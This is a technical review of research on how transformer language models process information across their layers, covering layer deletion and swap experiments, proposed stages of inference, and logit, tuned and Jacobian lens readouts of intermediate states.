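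The first stage is *detokenization*, the assembly of word pieces and neighbouring tokens into words and names. To combine the four pieces of "Pietro Mennea", a model has to move information between adjacent positions, so its early attention should be local. Lad and colleagues found that early layers give more attention to the five preceding tokens than later layers do. They also identified an early attention head in Pythia 2.8B that gathers the pieces of four-token words. Attention also writes more to the residual stream, relative to the MLP, in the first few layers. These results fit the proposal, although local attention would be equally useful for working out grammar.

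Catastrophic damage, which Lad and colleagues list as the stage's observable signature, is weaker evidence. If assembling names took several layers, deleting the second or third should also do serious damage. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had earlier found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The same paper notes that previous research had found the first layer exceptionally important in ResNets, image-recognition networks whose layers also add to a running sum. ResNets have no word pieces to join, so heavy dependence on the first layer may be a general property of networks built this way.

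Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding. This makes particular sense for Pythia, whose first MLP runs in parallel with the first attention component and so depends only on the current token. Deleting the first layer then gives the rest of the network a kind of input it has never processed, so the damage would be severe regardless of how many layers it takes to assemble names.

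In the second stage, *feature engineering*, the model builds up content but makes little progress towards a specific next token. Much of the evidence comes from earlier studies, including one in which probes for places and dates improved steadily through the early and middle layers. The 2025 revision adds a probe for word sense, which identifies what a word means in context (such as whether a "bank" is the side of a river or a lender). Its accuracy peaks in the middle of the model, while the entropy of the logit lens is still high.

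The two results come from different readouts, so they do not quite establish that the model represents the word's meaning before it starts forming its prediction. "Little progress" here means little progress detectable with the logit lens.

The revision is also inconsistent about the lens's KL divergence. The section on feature engineering describes the divergence as low in the early layers, but the next section has it falling from the middle of the model onwards. The argument needs the early value to be high, and the reported entropy points the same way. In the extreme case of a lens that spreads its probability evenly over $V$ tokens, the divergence from the final output $p$ is

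$$\mathrm{KL} = \log_2 V - H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the final output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and an output entropy of 3 bits, that comes to 12.6 bits. A nearly even distribution can have a low divergence only if the final output is nearly even as well, which would make the model useless. "Low" is therefore probably a slip for "high". The 2024 version avoids the problem by describing very little progress towards a prediction in these layers.

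The proposed third stage is *prediction ensembling*, in which many components together turn content into candidate next tokens. Lad and colleagues compare it to a vote, since deleting any one layer in this stage changes the result little. The main sign of this stage is that KL divergence starts to fall about halfway through the model, at roughly the depth where neurons that promote particular tokens become common. The fall is steeper and smoother in GPT-2 and Phi than in Pythia.

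The divergence has to fall at some point because it is zero at the last layer by construction, so the finding is where the fall begins. The midpoint is six layers before the end of the smallest GPT-2 and 24 layers before the end of the largest. If the fall begins near the middle of both, its starting point scales with layer count instead of staying at a fixed distance from the output. However, Lad and colleagues describe the midpoint from the shape of curves and do not define an onset threshold, so the true starting points could differ between models by a tenth of the network or more.

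Their swap experiment offers a second sign of a midpoint transition that does not depend on the logit lens. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, they swapped neighbouring layers, then compared a moved layer's output with its own original output and with the original output of the neighbour it replaced. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

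In the proposed second stage, an MLP moved one position earlier produced output similar to that of the MLP it displaced. In both GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, this similarity dropped sharply around the midpoint, and after that a moved MLP's output stayed mostly the same as in its original position. The earlier MLPs behave like successive steps of one process, while the later ones are more specialised. In the later layers, the outputs of neighbouring attention components became more alike in GPT-2 XL but closer to orthogonal in Pythia 1.4B.

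In the final stage, which the 2024 version calls *residual sharpening*, the model finalises its output distribution. Neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens are most common in the last few layers, and MLP outputs are largest there in all 11 models. The logit lens continues to approach the final output after 90% of depth, in some models faster than before. In Pythia, entropy sometimes rises at the end, meaning the model becomes less certain, so "sharpening" is a misleading name. The published version renames the stage *residual calibration*, which covers changes in both directions.

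### From universal stages to a hypothesis

The 2024 abstract hypothesises "four universal stages of inference" across eight models. The body of that version was already more cautious, describing the evidence as tentative and the boundaries as fuzzy, and allowing more than one stage to occur at once. The abstract of the NeurIPS version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, drops "universal" and presents a hypothesis about stages observed in diverse model families and sizes. It also omits the earlier statement that models with more layers are more robust. In the revised paper, "universal" remains only in a caption and a table title.

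The weaker claim is more about the order of events than about a common depth. A researcher could use it to predict that a model assembles a name before it produces an answer about that name, but would still need measured stage boundaries for that model to predict which layer to examine.

### Redundancy without stages

Lad and colleagues attribute the tolerance of the middle layers partly to the residual stream, which lets information bypass any single layer. On their account, training produces many short, parallel computational routes, so losing one does little harm. This explanation does not require stages, because a model whose middle layers all repeated one operation would also still work if any one of them were removed.

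Conversely, a layer that does important work may look expendable because later layers compensate when it is missing. Lad and colleagues cite studies of this effect, called *self-repair*.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven major open models. If layer $l+1$ normally undoes part of what layer $l$ writes, deleting layer $l$ will change the output less than the size of its contribution would suggest, making the layer look more expendable.

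The first-order formulas can be used to estimate roughly how much of the results this could explain. Suppose the next layer undoes a share $c$ of what layer $l$ writes, so that $J_{l+1} f_l = -c f_l$. A deletion then changes the state by $-(1-c) f_l$, and a swap changes it by $c f_l$ plus layer $l$'s response to its neighbour. If $c$ were well above a half, swaps would tend to do more harm than deletions. Lad and colleagues found the opposite in the middle layers of GPT-2 and Pythia. This calculation suggests that correction may contribute to those models' tolerance but is unlikely to be the main cause. However, effects of this size may be too large for a first-order estimate, and the two studies may not have covered the same models.

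### Swaps and deletions in newer models

More recent work also finds that models can lose or exchange some layers with little loss of performance, but the result depends on the intervention. *No Free Swap* (2026) compares *replacement*, in which one layer takes the place of another, with *interchange*, in which two layers trade places, as in the experiment by Lad and colleagues. The comparison is meant to help developers find layers they can remove to make a model smaller. For Llama and Mistral models, both tests indicate high redundancy, and either is a reasonable guide.

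The replacement and interchange tests give different results for Qwen3-8B and Pythia 1.4B. Removing the layers that replacement marks as redundant gave the worst results of any method that judges layers by their effect on the output. Choosing layers by interchange did at least as well as a standard iterative pruning method when few layers were removed, and stayed within the same order of magnitude when more were. Which layers of Qwen3-8B count as "tolerant" would therefore depend on the test used. *No Free Swap* recommends running both tests on the specific model before removing or merging many layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that relative depth alone predicts how a layer will respond.

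Training can also change how well a model tolerates swaps. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) compares the effects of swaps on conventional models and on looped models, which reuse the same layers several times. In tests of predicting the last word of a passage and tracking the values of variables, swapping blocks of two layers did much more damage to a fully looped model than to a conventional baseline. A model that looped only its middle layers, with separate layers at each end, held up better. Single-layer swaps also did more damage to looped models.

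Looped models also have residual streams, so additive connections do not guarantee tolerance to reordering. The partly looped model's advantage would make sense if the first and last layers have specialised roles, as Lad and colleagues propose. A simpler possibility is that a swap may apply on every pass through the loop, which would disrupt the fully looped model more times than the others.

*No Free Swap* measures which layers a model can do without, and *From Growing to Looping* compares ways of building a model, so neither tests the four stages as a whole. A full replication would need to run swaps, deletions, probes and lens measurements on the same newer models and report a boundary for each.

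### Ordinary text and factual answers

The million tokens in the original experiment came from random passages of ordinary text, where most tokens are not answers to factual questions. For example, the next word after "as soon as" might be "possible", which a model can predict from the phrase alone.

Average agreement can therefore hide a large loss of factual knowledge. Suppose that factual answers made up 1% of the million tokens, or 10,000. A disturbed model that kept 95% of the intact model's predictions would have changed 50,000, which could include every factual answer. The published range of 72–95% is compatible with middle layers being essential for recalling capitals, even if the model can predict common phrases without them.

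Averaging also hides differences in timing. If the lens decodes common phrases at 0.5 of depth and names at 0.9, the average KL divergence starts to fall at the midpoint, even though the predictions for names haven't changed there. Lad and colleagues warn that specific kinds of token probably follow more individual paths, with factual recall as their example. The later depths reported elsewhere, such as two-thirds for kinship words and 0.96 for mythological names, are therefore compatible with a midpoint transition in ordinary text. They don't confirm it, because the divergence can start to fall well before the right answer ranks first.

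A researcher could run the same interventions on prompts such as "The capital of France is" and score only the answer. This would show which layers the answer needs, but those layers may come well before the depth at which the answer becomes decodable, because deleting a layer removes it at every token position. If the model no longer answers "Paris" without layer 8, the damage may have occurred at "France", where the model was still gathering facts about the country, many layers before the answer could be decoded at "is".

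## Reading intermediate layers with the model's own output layer

With the logit lens, a researcher examines one token position at a time, whereas deleting a layer disturbs every position. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in August 2020 in a post on the forum LessWrong, "interpreting GPT: the logit lens".

### From an intermediate state to candidate words

For the prompt "The capital of France is", a researcher runs the model once and saves the vector at "is" after every layer. The researcher then applies the model's final normalisation, unembedding and softmax to each vector, which gives one probability distribution per layer. This method needs no training, so two laboratories using the same model and prompts should get the same distributions.

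Barez and colleagues leave the normalisation out of their formula. In Llama and Qwen models, this step divides the vector by its root mean square, $r_l$, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The division scales all scores equally, so it changes the probabilities but not the ranking. The learned weights can change both, and training fitted them only to last-layer states.

Let $z_l$ be the score that the lens gives "Paris" at layer $l$, and let $w$ be the row for "Paris" in the unembedding, multiplied by those learned weights. The model's final score for "Paris" is then

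$$z_L = \frac{r_l}{r_L}\, z_l + \frac{1}{r_L} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} w \cdot f_k$$

where $f_k$ is the vector that layer $k$ adds at the answer position. The first term is the lens score, rescaled. The second is everything that the remaining layers add in the direction of "Paris". Curth and colleagues point out that the lens in effect assumes these remaining contributions to be zero.

That assumption is usually false, which limits what we can conclude from a reading. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

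Researchers can also examine the terms of the sum one at a time, a method called *direct logit attribution*. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a single layer often supplies most of the boost for the correct token in factual recall. Such a layer would make the answer appear abruptly in the logit lens. But researchers cannot tell from the boost alone whether the layer retrieved the fact or rewrote an answer already present in another form.

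### Late computation or late translation

The lens misses answers that the model represents outside the directions its output layer uses. If an answer first becomes decodable at a late layer, the model may have computed it late, or it may have computed it earlier and only later converted it into a form the output layer can decode.

A model with two-coordinate states, leaving out normalisation, shows how a state can contain the answer before the lens can decode it. Let the unembedding row for "Paris" be $(1, 0)$ and the row for "Lyon" be $(-1, 0)$. Suppose that at layer 20 the state is $(0, 3)$ whenever the answer is Paris and $(0, -3)$ whenever it is Lyon. The lens gives both cities a score of 0, and so a probability of 50% each, although the second coordinate always distinguishes the two answers. If layer 28 copies the second coordinate into the first, the state for Paris becomes $(3, 3)$.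 The scores for Paris and Lyon are then 3 and −3, and "Paris" gets a probability of 99.8%. The lens therefore places the onset at layer 28, although that layer added no information about which city was right.

Rana has evidence that real models encode answers outside the output directions. He removed the part of every state that lay along the unembedding rows of all 62 answer names in his test. A logit lens applied to what remained would give all those names the same score. He then repeated his own readout, which compares a state with the average state for each answer. At 90% of depth, it still identified the model's answer in 94% of cases in Llama 3.1 8B, the same as before the removal, and its accuracy fell by at most one percentage point in the other three models. He cautions that the remaining signal could be the model's preparation to output the word, encoded in other coordinates.

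How much depth the translation costs depends on the threshold. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the logit lens with a *tuned lens*, which first converts each state with a matrix fitted to data, on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. These are the shares of tokens for which each lens ranked the correct next token first:

| Layer (counted from 1) | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
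| Logit lens (%) | 3.9 | 8.6 | 10.8 | 17.0 | 22.7 | 29.5 | 34.4 | 39.0 |
| Tuned lens (%) | 10.7 | 16.2 | 19.0 | 24.6 | 29.7 | 34.9 | 37.3 | 39.0 |

The tuned lens passes 10% accuracy at layer 3 and the logit lens at layer 7, a difference of a third of the network's depth. At a threshold of 19.5%, half the final accuracy, the layers are 8 and 9, a difference of only a twelfth. A low threshold therefore makes the logit lens's onset much more sensitive to the coordinates in which the model represents its predictions. However, the tuned lens's fitted matrix may do some of the predicting rather than only convert between coordinates, in which case these differences overstate the effect of the coordinates.

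*Darkness Visible* also gives three examples from the same model. "Lincoln" becomes the top prediction after "Abraham" in the first layer. In another prompt, "moon" overtakes "planet" in layer 11, and in a prompt about the speed of light, "second" ranks first only in layer 12. Three examples cannot establish a typical depth, but they span the whole network, so an average onset could vary widely with the choice of questions.

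### Family relations from about two-thirds of depth

Curth and colleagues at Microsoft Research made the broadest logit-lens comparison of model families, using stories about family relationships. In a story with two *hops*, or links, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, so the model should infer that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The study used 100 stories for each number of hops from two to ten, 900 in all, with no distracting details.

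Every story ended with a sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", so the model's next token had to be the relation. The researchers excluded in-law relations, which most tokenizers split into several tokens, leaving 14 possible answers, from "mother" and "father" to "niece" and "nephew". They tested 29 models of up to 14 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 series, and gave each model only the story, without the chat template that some normally use.

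At each layer, they applied the lens to the last token and recorded three quantities:

- the total probability of the 14 relation words
- whether the correct word ranked first in the whole vocabulary
- whether the correct word ranked first among the 14

In every model, the total probability of relation words became very high from about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The depth differed between families but was consistent within them. Phi-4 reached this point earliest and the Qwen2.5 models latest, while the Pythia models followed a non-monotonic pattern. In almost all models, the total dipped in the final layers.

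The GPT-2 models differ fourfold in layer count, yet answers become decodable at a similar relative depth in each, which is evidence against a fixed number of layers before the output. But Curth and colleagues estimated "around two-thirds" from their curves without setting a threshold, so the result cannot show whether the fraction is constant or changes modestly with model size.

A high total probability for relation words is weak evidence that the correct one is likely. A kinship word is a likely continuation of "Elizabeth is Michael's" regardless of the story. If a layer spread a total probability of 0.98 evenly over the 14 words, the correct word would get only 0.07.

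Their figures for the final output suggest that this was a real problem for the older models. They report the perplexity of the correct word, which is roughly one divided by the probability that the model typically gives it. It was 34.1 for the smallest GPT-2 and 12.0 for the largest, and for Pythia it fell from 32.1 at 160 million parameters to 7.8 at 2.8 billion. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 14 words would score 14, and five of these eight models scored higher, which is worse. A model that spread it evenly over only the seven words of the correct gender would score 7, and none of the eight scored that low. Some of the excess perplexity comes from probability given to words that are not relations, but for GPT-2 and Pythia the two-thirds mark is best described as the depth at which the *kind* of answer becomes readable.

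The model also gets the answers, such as how Elizabeth is related to Michael, from the prompt. To name the capital of France, it would have to retrieve an association stored during training. That retrieval could finish before or after the depth at which the model works out the answers to these stories, and the experiment doesn't test which.

### Harder stories and longer chains

In most of the smaller models, the probability of relation words and the accuracy of the top word began to rise at the same layer regardless of the number of hops. Accuracy was poor at every level of difficulty, so difficulty could have little effect. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both measures began to rise several layers earlier for the easier stories.

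In a 28-layer model such as Qwen2.5-7B, three layers are about 11 percentage points of relative depth. Differences between families can be that small, so questions that are easy for one family and hard for another could by themselves produce a difference in onset. Matching models on whether they answer correctly would not entirely remove the problem, since two models can both correctly answer a question that is easy for only one of them.

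Results from Phi-4-Reasoning also show why the final output is not always the right reference. On ten-hop stories, the model's accuracy through the lens reached 50% in intermediate layers but fell to 10% at the last layer, where the top token was often a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that the missing chat format is partly responsible.

They supplemented the lens with activation patching on up to 30 stories per setting. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", then restored the original state at one token and one layer to test whether the original answer came back. In longer stories, information about the changed word left that word's position at earlier layers. It also reached the answer position earlier on average, but not when the stories contained more varied relations.

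The lens and patching order short and long stories differently. With the lens, answers to short stories become readable at earlier layers in the larger models. With patching, information from long stories starts to arrive at earlier layers in the stories about siblings. These findings could both be true if long chains require more processing at the answer position after the information arrives. Reporting a single "depth of the answer" would hide this gap between the information arriving and the answer becoming readable.

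### What fine-tuning does to the onset

Curth and colleagues then trained the GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, which makes it possible to compare onsets in networks with identical architecture. They trained each model on 1,000 stories for 20 epochs and computed the loss only on the answer token. They replaced people's names with labels such as "Person1" so that the models could not memorise families.

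One version used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which learns small additions to selected weight matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Here it changed only the attention components. The other version, full fine-tuning, changed every parameter. Both taught the models to solve new stories of the lengths used in training, but they had different effects on depth:

| | LoRA on attention | Full fine-tuning |
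|---|---|---|
| Depth at which relation words become readable | Similar to the original model | Much earlier, especially in larger models |
| Harder stories resolve later | Little sign of it | Yes, especially in larger models |
| Stories of 11 to 15 hops | No loss of performance | Worse performance |
| Perplexity of GPT-2 XL on ordinary text (originally 14.2) | About 14.5 | Over 1,000 |

In GPT-2 XL, LoRA lowered the perplexity of the correct word from 12.0 to about 1.0, which is near certainty, but relation words still became readable at about the same depth. This is hard to explain if the onset marks the depth at which a model works out its answer. It is easier to explain if the onset depends mainly on where the network converts its content into output coordinates, since LoRA left the MLPs and the unembedding unchanged.

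The onset can also change within one architecture. Full fine-tuning made the relation words decodable much closer to the input without changing the number of layers. The fully fine-tuned models could no longer model ordinary text, so their early layers only had to serve the relation task. The models may have computed the relations sooner, kept their states closer to the output coordinates throughout, or both.

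Curth and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the differences between families and suggest that, since the architectures are similar, differences in training affect how closely the residual stream stays aligned with the output vocabulary. On this view, the output layer could decode answers earlier in Phi-4 than in Qwen2.5 even if both models solve the problem at the same relative depth.

### A remembered capital against one in the prompt

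*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested factual recall with prompts that first state something false, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for the capital of Poland. The model can answer "Warsaw" from memory or repeat "London" from the prompt.

They ran 31 models: seven sizes of Pythia, four of GPT-2, eleven Qwen3 models and nine from Mistral's Ministral-3 series. The Qwen3 and Ministral-3 sets include versions from before and after instruction training. At every layer, they applied the logit lens to the last token and computed

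$$\Delta_l = \log P_l(\text{London}) - \log P_l(\text{Warsaw})$$

using the first token of each name. They averaged this gap over 500 prompts in each of four conditions. The false claim was either asserted or negated, and the question followed either immediately or after 128 tokens of unrelated prose.

In all the families, the gap opened decisively only in the second half of the network. Fouilhé and colleagues name no exceptions, but they don't define a threshold for "decisively" or report the layer where this happens in each model. The onset could therefore be at any relative depth from 0.5 to 1.

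The gap also measures preference between two answers, not whether either is readable. It is zero when both cities have a probability of 0.4 and when both have a probability of one in a million. "Warsaw" could be among the top candidates well before the curves separate if "London" is equally probable.

Averaging the gap across prompts adds another ambiguity, because opposite preferences cancel out. If a model favours London on half the prompts, with a gap of 4, and Warsaw on the other half, with a gap of −4, the mean is zero even though the model clearly favours one answer on every prompt. On the capitals task, the models gave the remembered answer about 30% of the time on average, so some cancellation is likely. Plotting the average absolute gap, or separate curves for prompts grouped by the model's final answer, would avoid this problem.

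Fouilhé and colleagues found that, without a false claim, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters answered at least 85% of the questions about capitals correctly. In smaller models, a preference for "London" may only mean that the model could not recall the correct capital, so there may be no competition between the two answers to measure.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. The instruction-trained Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital under the standard wording, but did so 95% of the time when a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" replaced the question. The lens curves use only the standard wording, so it is unknown whether such a reversal also changes the depth of separation.

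### When the answer is a letter

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, report depths for individual models. They gave four instruction-trained models 100 four-option questions from each of four datasets. The datasets cover common sense, science and graduate-level subjects. They used the logit lens to rank the letters A to D at every layer.

Their "hard decision layer" is the layer at which the average rank of the model's final answer letter improves most over the previous layer. (The printed formula has its sign reversed and would select the layer where the rank worsens most, but their description and results are clear.) In Llama 3.1 8B this is usually layer 18 of 32, or 0.56 of depth. It is layer 25 of 36 (0.69) in Qwen3-4B and usually layer 32 of 40 (0.80) in IBM's Granite 3.3 2B.

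Before that layer, accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy on the common-sense questions then jumped from 26% to 87%, about the same as the 86% at the output. In Llama, only part of the rise came in this jump, with accuracy on the same questions going from 24% to 63% and later reaching 80%.

On the hardest dataset, SuperGPQA, the layer moved from 18 to 23 in Llama and from 32 to 33 in Granite, although they describe it as fixed for each model. The shift in Llama is 16 percentage points of relative depth, more than the usual difference between Llama and Qwen. They also suggest that models with more parameters reach an answer earlier, but the four models come from four developers, so the effect of size cannot be separated from that of their other differences.

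LoRA fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen and Llama without moving the layer, much as it left the onset of relation words in place for GPT-2 and Pythia. Changing the number of options from three to five did not move the layer either. But the transition was sharper for letters and ordinary numerals than for Roman numerals, which suggests that the measurement depends partly on how the model handles labels. A letter is also a poor substitute for a recalled name, because the model may identify the right option some layers before it connects that option with "C". The lens scores only the letters, so it would not detect that earlier step.

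### How far the criterion explains the differences

The following table puts the cross-family results side by side, with the depth at which each readout first met its criterion or, for multiple choice, changed most:

| Study | Models | Question | Criterion | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curth and colleagues | 29 models: GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 | Family relation inferred from a story | High total probability for any of 14 relation words | About 0.67, varying by family |
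| Fouilhé and colleagues | 31 models: Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3, Ministral-3 | Capital city, with a false answer in the prompt | Remembered and stated answers separate on average | After 0.5 |
| Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | Llama 3.1 8B; Qwen3-4B; Granite 3.3 2B | Multiple choice | Largest one-layer improvement in the chosen letter's rank | 0.56 (0.72 on SuperGPQA); 0.69; 0.80 (0.83 on SuperGPQA) |
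| Chelombitko and colleagues | 18 models from eight families | Name of a mythological figure | First token of the right name ranks first in 5% of cases | 0.88–0.97 |

The mythology study is the only one in which the model must recall a name that the prompt doesn't supply, so the table has no second measurement of this kind of recall.

An invented example shows how much the criterion can matter. Suppose that a prompt calls London the capital of Poland and then asks for the capital, and that the lens gives these probabilities:

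| Relative depth | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any city | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Warsaw | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| London | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Kraków | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The total probability of city names passes one half at a relative depth of 0.7. Warsaw becomes at least twice as probable as London at 0.8, though Kraków is still ahead of both, and Warsaw ranks first at 0.9. These three onsets span a fifth of the network's depth, even though the model and prompt are the same.

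The choice of rank threshold can change the measured onset even more. Barez and colleagues describe a 12-layer model that has to continue the sequence A B C A B. The correct token, C, might enter the top 20 at layer 6 but reach first place only at the last layer, so its onset would be 0.5 with a top-20 threshold and 1.0 with a top-1 threshold. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) uses an even stricter standard, the depth at which the top token changes for the last time.

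The different criteria alone could therefore explain the difference in depth between relation words and mythological names. Tokenization probably adds to that difference. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that correctly recalled facts need more depth when the answer has several tokens, and that the first token needs more than the rest. The relation words in the stories were all single tokens, while many mythological names have several, and the mythology study looked for the first.

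The choice of criterion is less able to explain differences between models within one study, because the same test was used for every model, but it can still distort those differences. At its usual decision layer, Llama reaches 79% of its final accuracy on the common-sense questions, while Qwen3-4B is already at its final level. A criterion of 90% of final accuracy would move Llama's onset later but not Qwen's, so the 0.13 difference between them would shrink and might disappear.

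A readout that avoids the output layer gives some support to the finding that answers become decodable earlier in Llama than in Qwen. Rana's onset also comes earlier in Llama 3.1 8B than in Qwen2.5 7B, and Curth and colleagues found Qwen2.5 to be the latest family. Late translation into output words could explain the logit-lens result, but it explains Rana's less naturally, because his result barely changes when he removes the directions of those words. Some of the delay in Qwen2.5 7B may therefore be a real delay in the answer's arrival at the last position. The evidence for a difference between whole families is weaker, since Rana's onset for Llama 3.2 1B is closer to that of Qwen2.5 7B than to that of Llama 3.1 8B.

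## Reading intermediate layers through a fitted translation

A researcher can look for answers that the logit lens misses by translating a state before applying the output layer. This kind of readout is a *fitted lens*. For each layer, researchers use data to estimate a matrix that maps that layer's states towards the coordinates of the last layer. But the matrix may also perform some of the remaining layers' computation, making the answer seem to appear before the model has computed it.

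The *tuned lens*, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns its matrix by predicting the model's final output. The *Jacobian lens*, which the AI company Anthropic published in July 2026, takes its matrix from the model's derivatives.

### The tuned lens

For each layer $l$, the tuned lens has a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$:

$$\mathrm{tuned}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big)$$

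The matrix $A_l$ can rotate and stretch the state, and the vector $b_l$, called the bias, shifts every state by the same amount. If $A_l$ leaves the state unchanged and $b_l$ is zero, the translation is the logit lens. In the earlier example with two-coordinate states, a matrix that copies the second coordinate into the first would make "Paris" readable at layer 20 instead of layer 28.

Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final one. Pythia 6.9B has a width of 4,096, so each $A_l$ contains about 16.8 million numbers. That is enough for the lens to learn a good deal about which words follow which states, as well as how to convert a layer's coordinates to the final layer's.

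### Recalled facts and the length of the answer

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* applies the tuned lens to factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Its questions come from MQuAKE, a dataset of 9,218 facts. A typical prompt is "The Statue of Liberty is located in", which the model should complete with "New York City". The study groups the answers by token count and keeps only those the model gets right. It then records the first layer at which each token passes a given rank.

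The reported averages for two of the models, both with 32 layers, are:

| Model | Answer with one token | First token of a longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | About layer 15 (0.47) | About layer 25 (0.78) |
| Llama 3 8B | About layer 20 (0.62) | About layer 25 (0.78) |

The families differ by about 16 percentage points of depth on one-token answers and hardly at all on longer ones. Some of the one-token difference may come from the tokenizers, since Llama 3's larger vocabulary encodes more of the rarer names as single tokens. Llama 3's one-token group contained 1,868 prompts and Pythia's 1,397. If the additional names were harder to recall, they would raise Llama 3's average depth.

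Later tokens of an answer become readable at much earlier layers than the first. In Pythia's three-token answers, the first token appears around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* interprets this as a sign that choosing the direction of the answer takes more computation. That is plausible because once the text reads "New York", a model can predict "City" from the phrase alone. The layer-12 figure is therefore weak evidence of how deep the model has to go to retrieve a fact.

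The comparison between tokens also uses different sets of prompts. For Pythia's two-token answers, the first-token average covers 353 prompts and the second-token average covers 2,085, presumably because the model was given the correct first token when predicting the second. So for most of those 2,085 prompts, the model could not produce the first token unaided. A cleaner test would follow both tokens on the same 353 prompts.

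Determiners such as "the" first become the top-ranked prediction around layer 5 in both Pythia and Llama 3, about 20 layers before the first token of a longer answer does.

### Guesses that belong to the lens

A lens trained to match the model's output falls back on generally likely tokens when the state contains little information it can use. If it could extract nothing from the early layers, it would minimise its loss by giving every prompt the model's average output distribution, so its top token would always be a very common one.

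In early layers, the tuned lens mostly predicts frequent tokens. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens ranks first for more than 75% of prompts, compared with about a third at the output. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* attributes these early guesses to the model rather than to bias in the lens, and reports two checks for such bias. Frequent tokens received comparable probability at every layer and at the output. They also still dominated the early layers after the most frequent token's training updates were cut by a factor of 1,000.

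The first check cannot settle the matter, because a lens that always returned the average output distribution would pass it. The second is stronger, but a more direct test would be to remove $b_l$ and see what remains. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran this test on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens without its bias gave almost the same distributions as the logit lens. They conclude that the tuned lens's advantage in those layers came from the bias alone, which does not depend on the input. The result may not carry over to Pythia, but it makes the lens a likely source of the early guesses.

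A constant bias cannot explain the factual results, because it adds the same vector for every prompt and so cannot favour "Paris" after a question about France and "Warsaw" after one about Poland. The matrix could do so if it had learned to turn a state that represents France into one that decodes to "Paris".

Gurnee and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. With the Jacobian lens, the top token in Sonnet 4.5 is first "color", then "Mars", then "red". With the tuned lens, "red" ranks first from 38% of depth onwards, and "Mars" appears only at lower ranks. They suggest that the tuned lens detects early what type of word comes next and returns the most likely word of that type. "Red" is a common colour, so the early reading could be correct by chance.

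Scoring only correct answers makes lucky guesses harder to detect. If a lens returned "English" for every question about a language, the answer would seem decodable very early on the questions where "English" is right, and most of the questions that expose the guess would be excluded. Changing the prompt would reveal the guess. If "red" ranked first at the same layer for a question about Neptune as for one about Mars, the reading would not be evidence that the model had identified Mars.

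*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* includes one check that does not depend on the tuned lens, but it covers only multiple choice. The study copied states from a sentiment task, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", into a run on questions with the options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when the copied states came from early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they came from later ones. The switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. The corresponding evidence for factual recall relies on the tuned lens, so any guessing by the lens would affect it.

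### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues avoid training on the output. They ask how a small change in an intermediate state would change the final one. For a single prompt, a matrix of derivatives, the *Jacobian*, gives the answer to first order:

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\, \Delta h_{l,t}$$

Here $t$ is the token position of the change, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. They average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, from text resembling the model's training data:

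$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

The readout then replaces all the remaining layers with this one matrix:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

For Sonnet 4.5, they in fact took the derivatives at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.

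The averaging is meant to separate a general disposition to say a word from effects specific to one prompt. Suppose a nudge along direction A raises the score of "Paris" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, while a nudge along direction B raises it by 1 in every context. A has the larger effect in any single context, but its effects average to zero, so only B contributes to the lens's score for "Paris".

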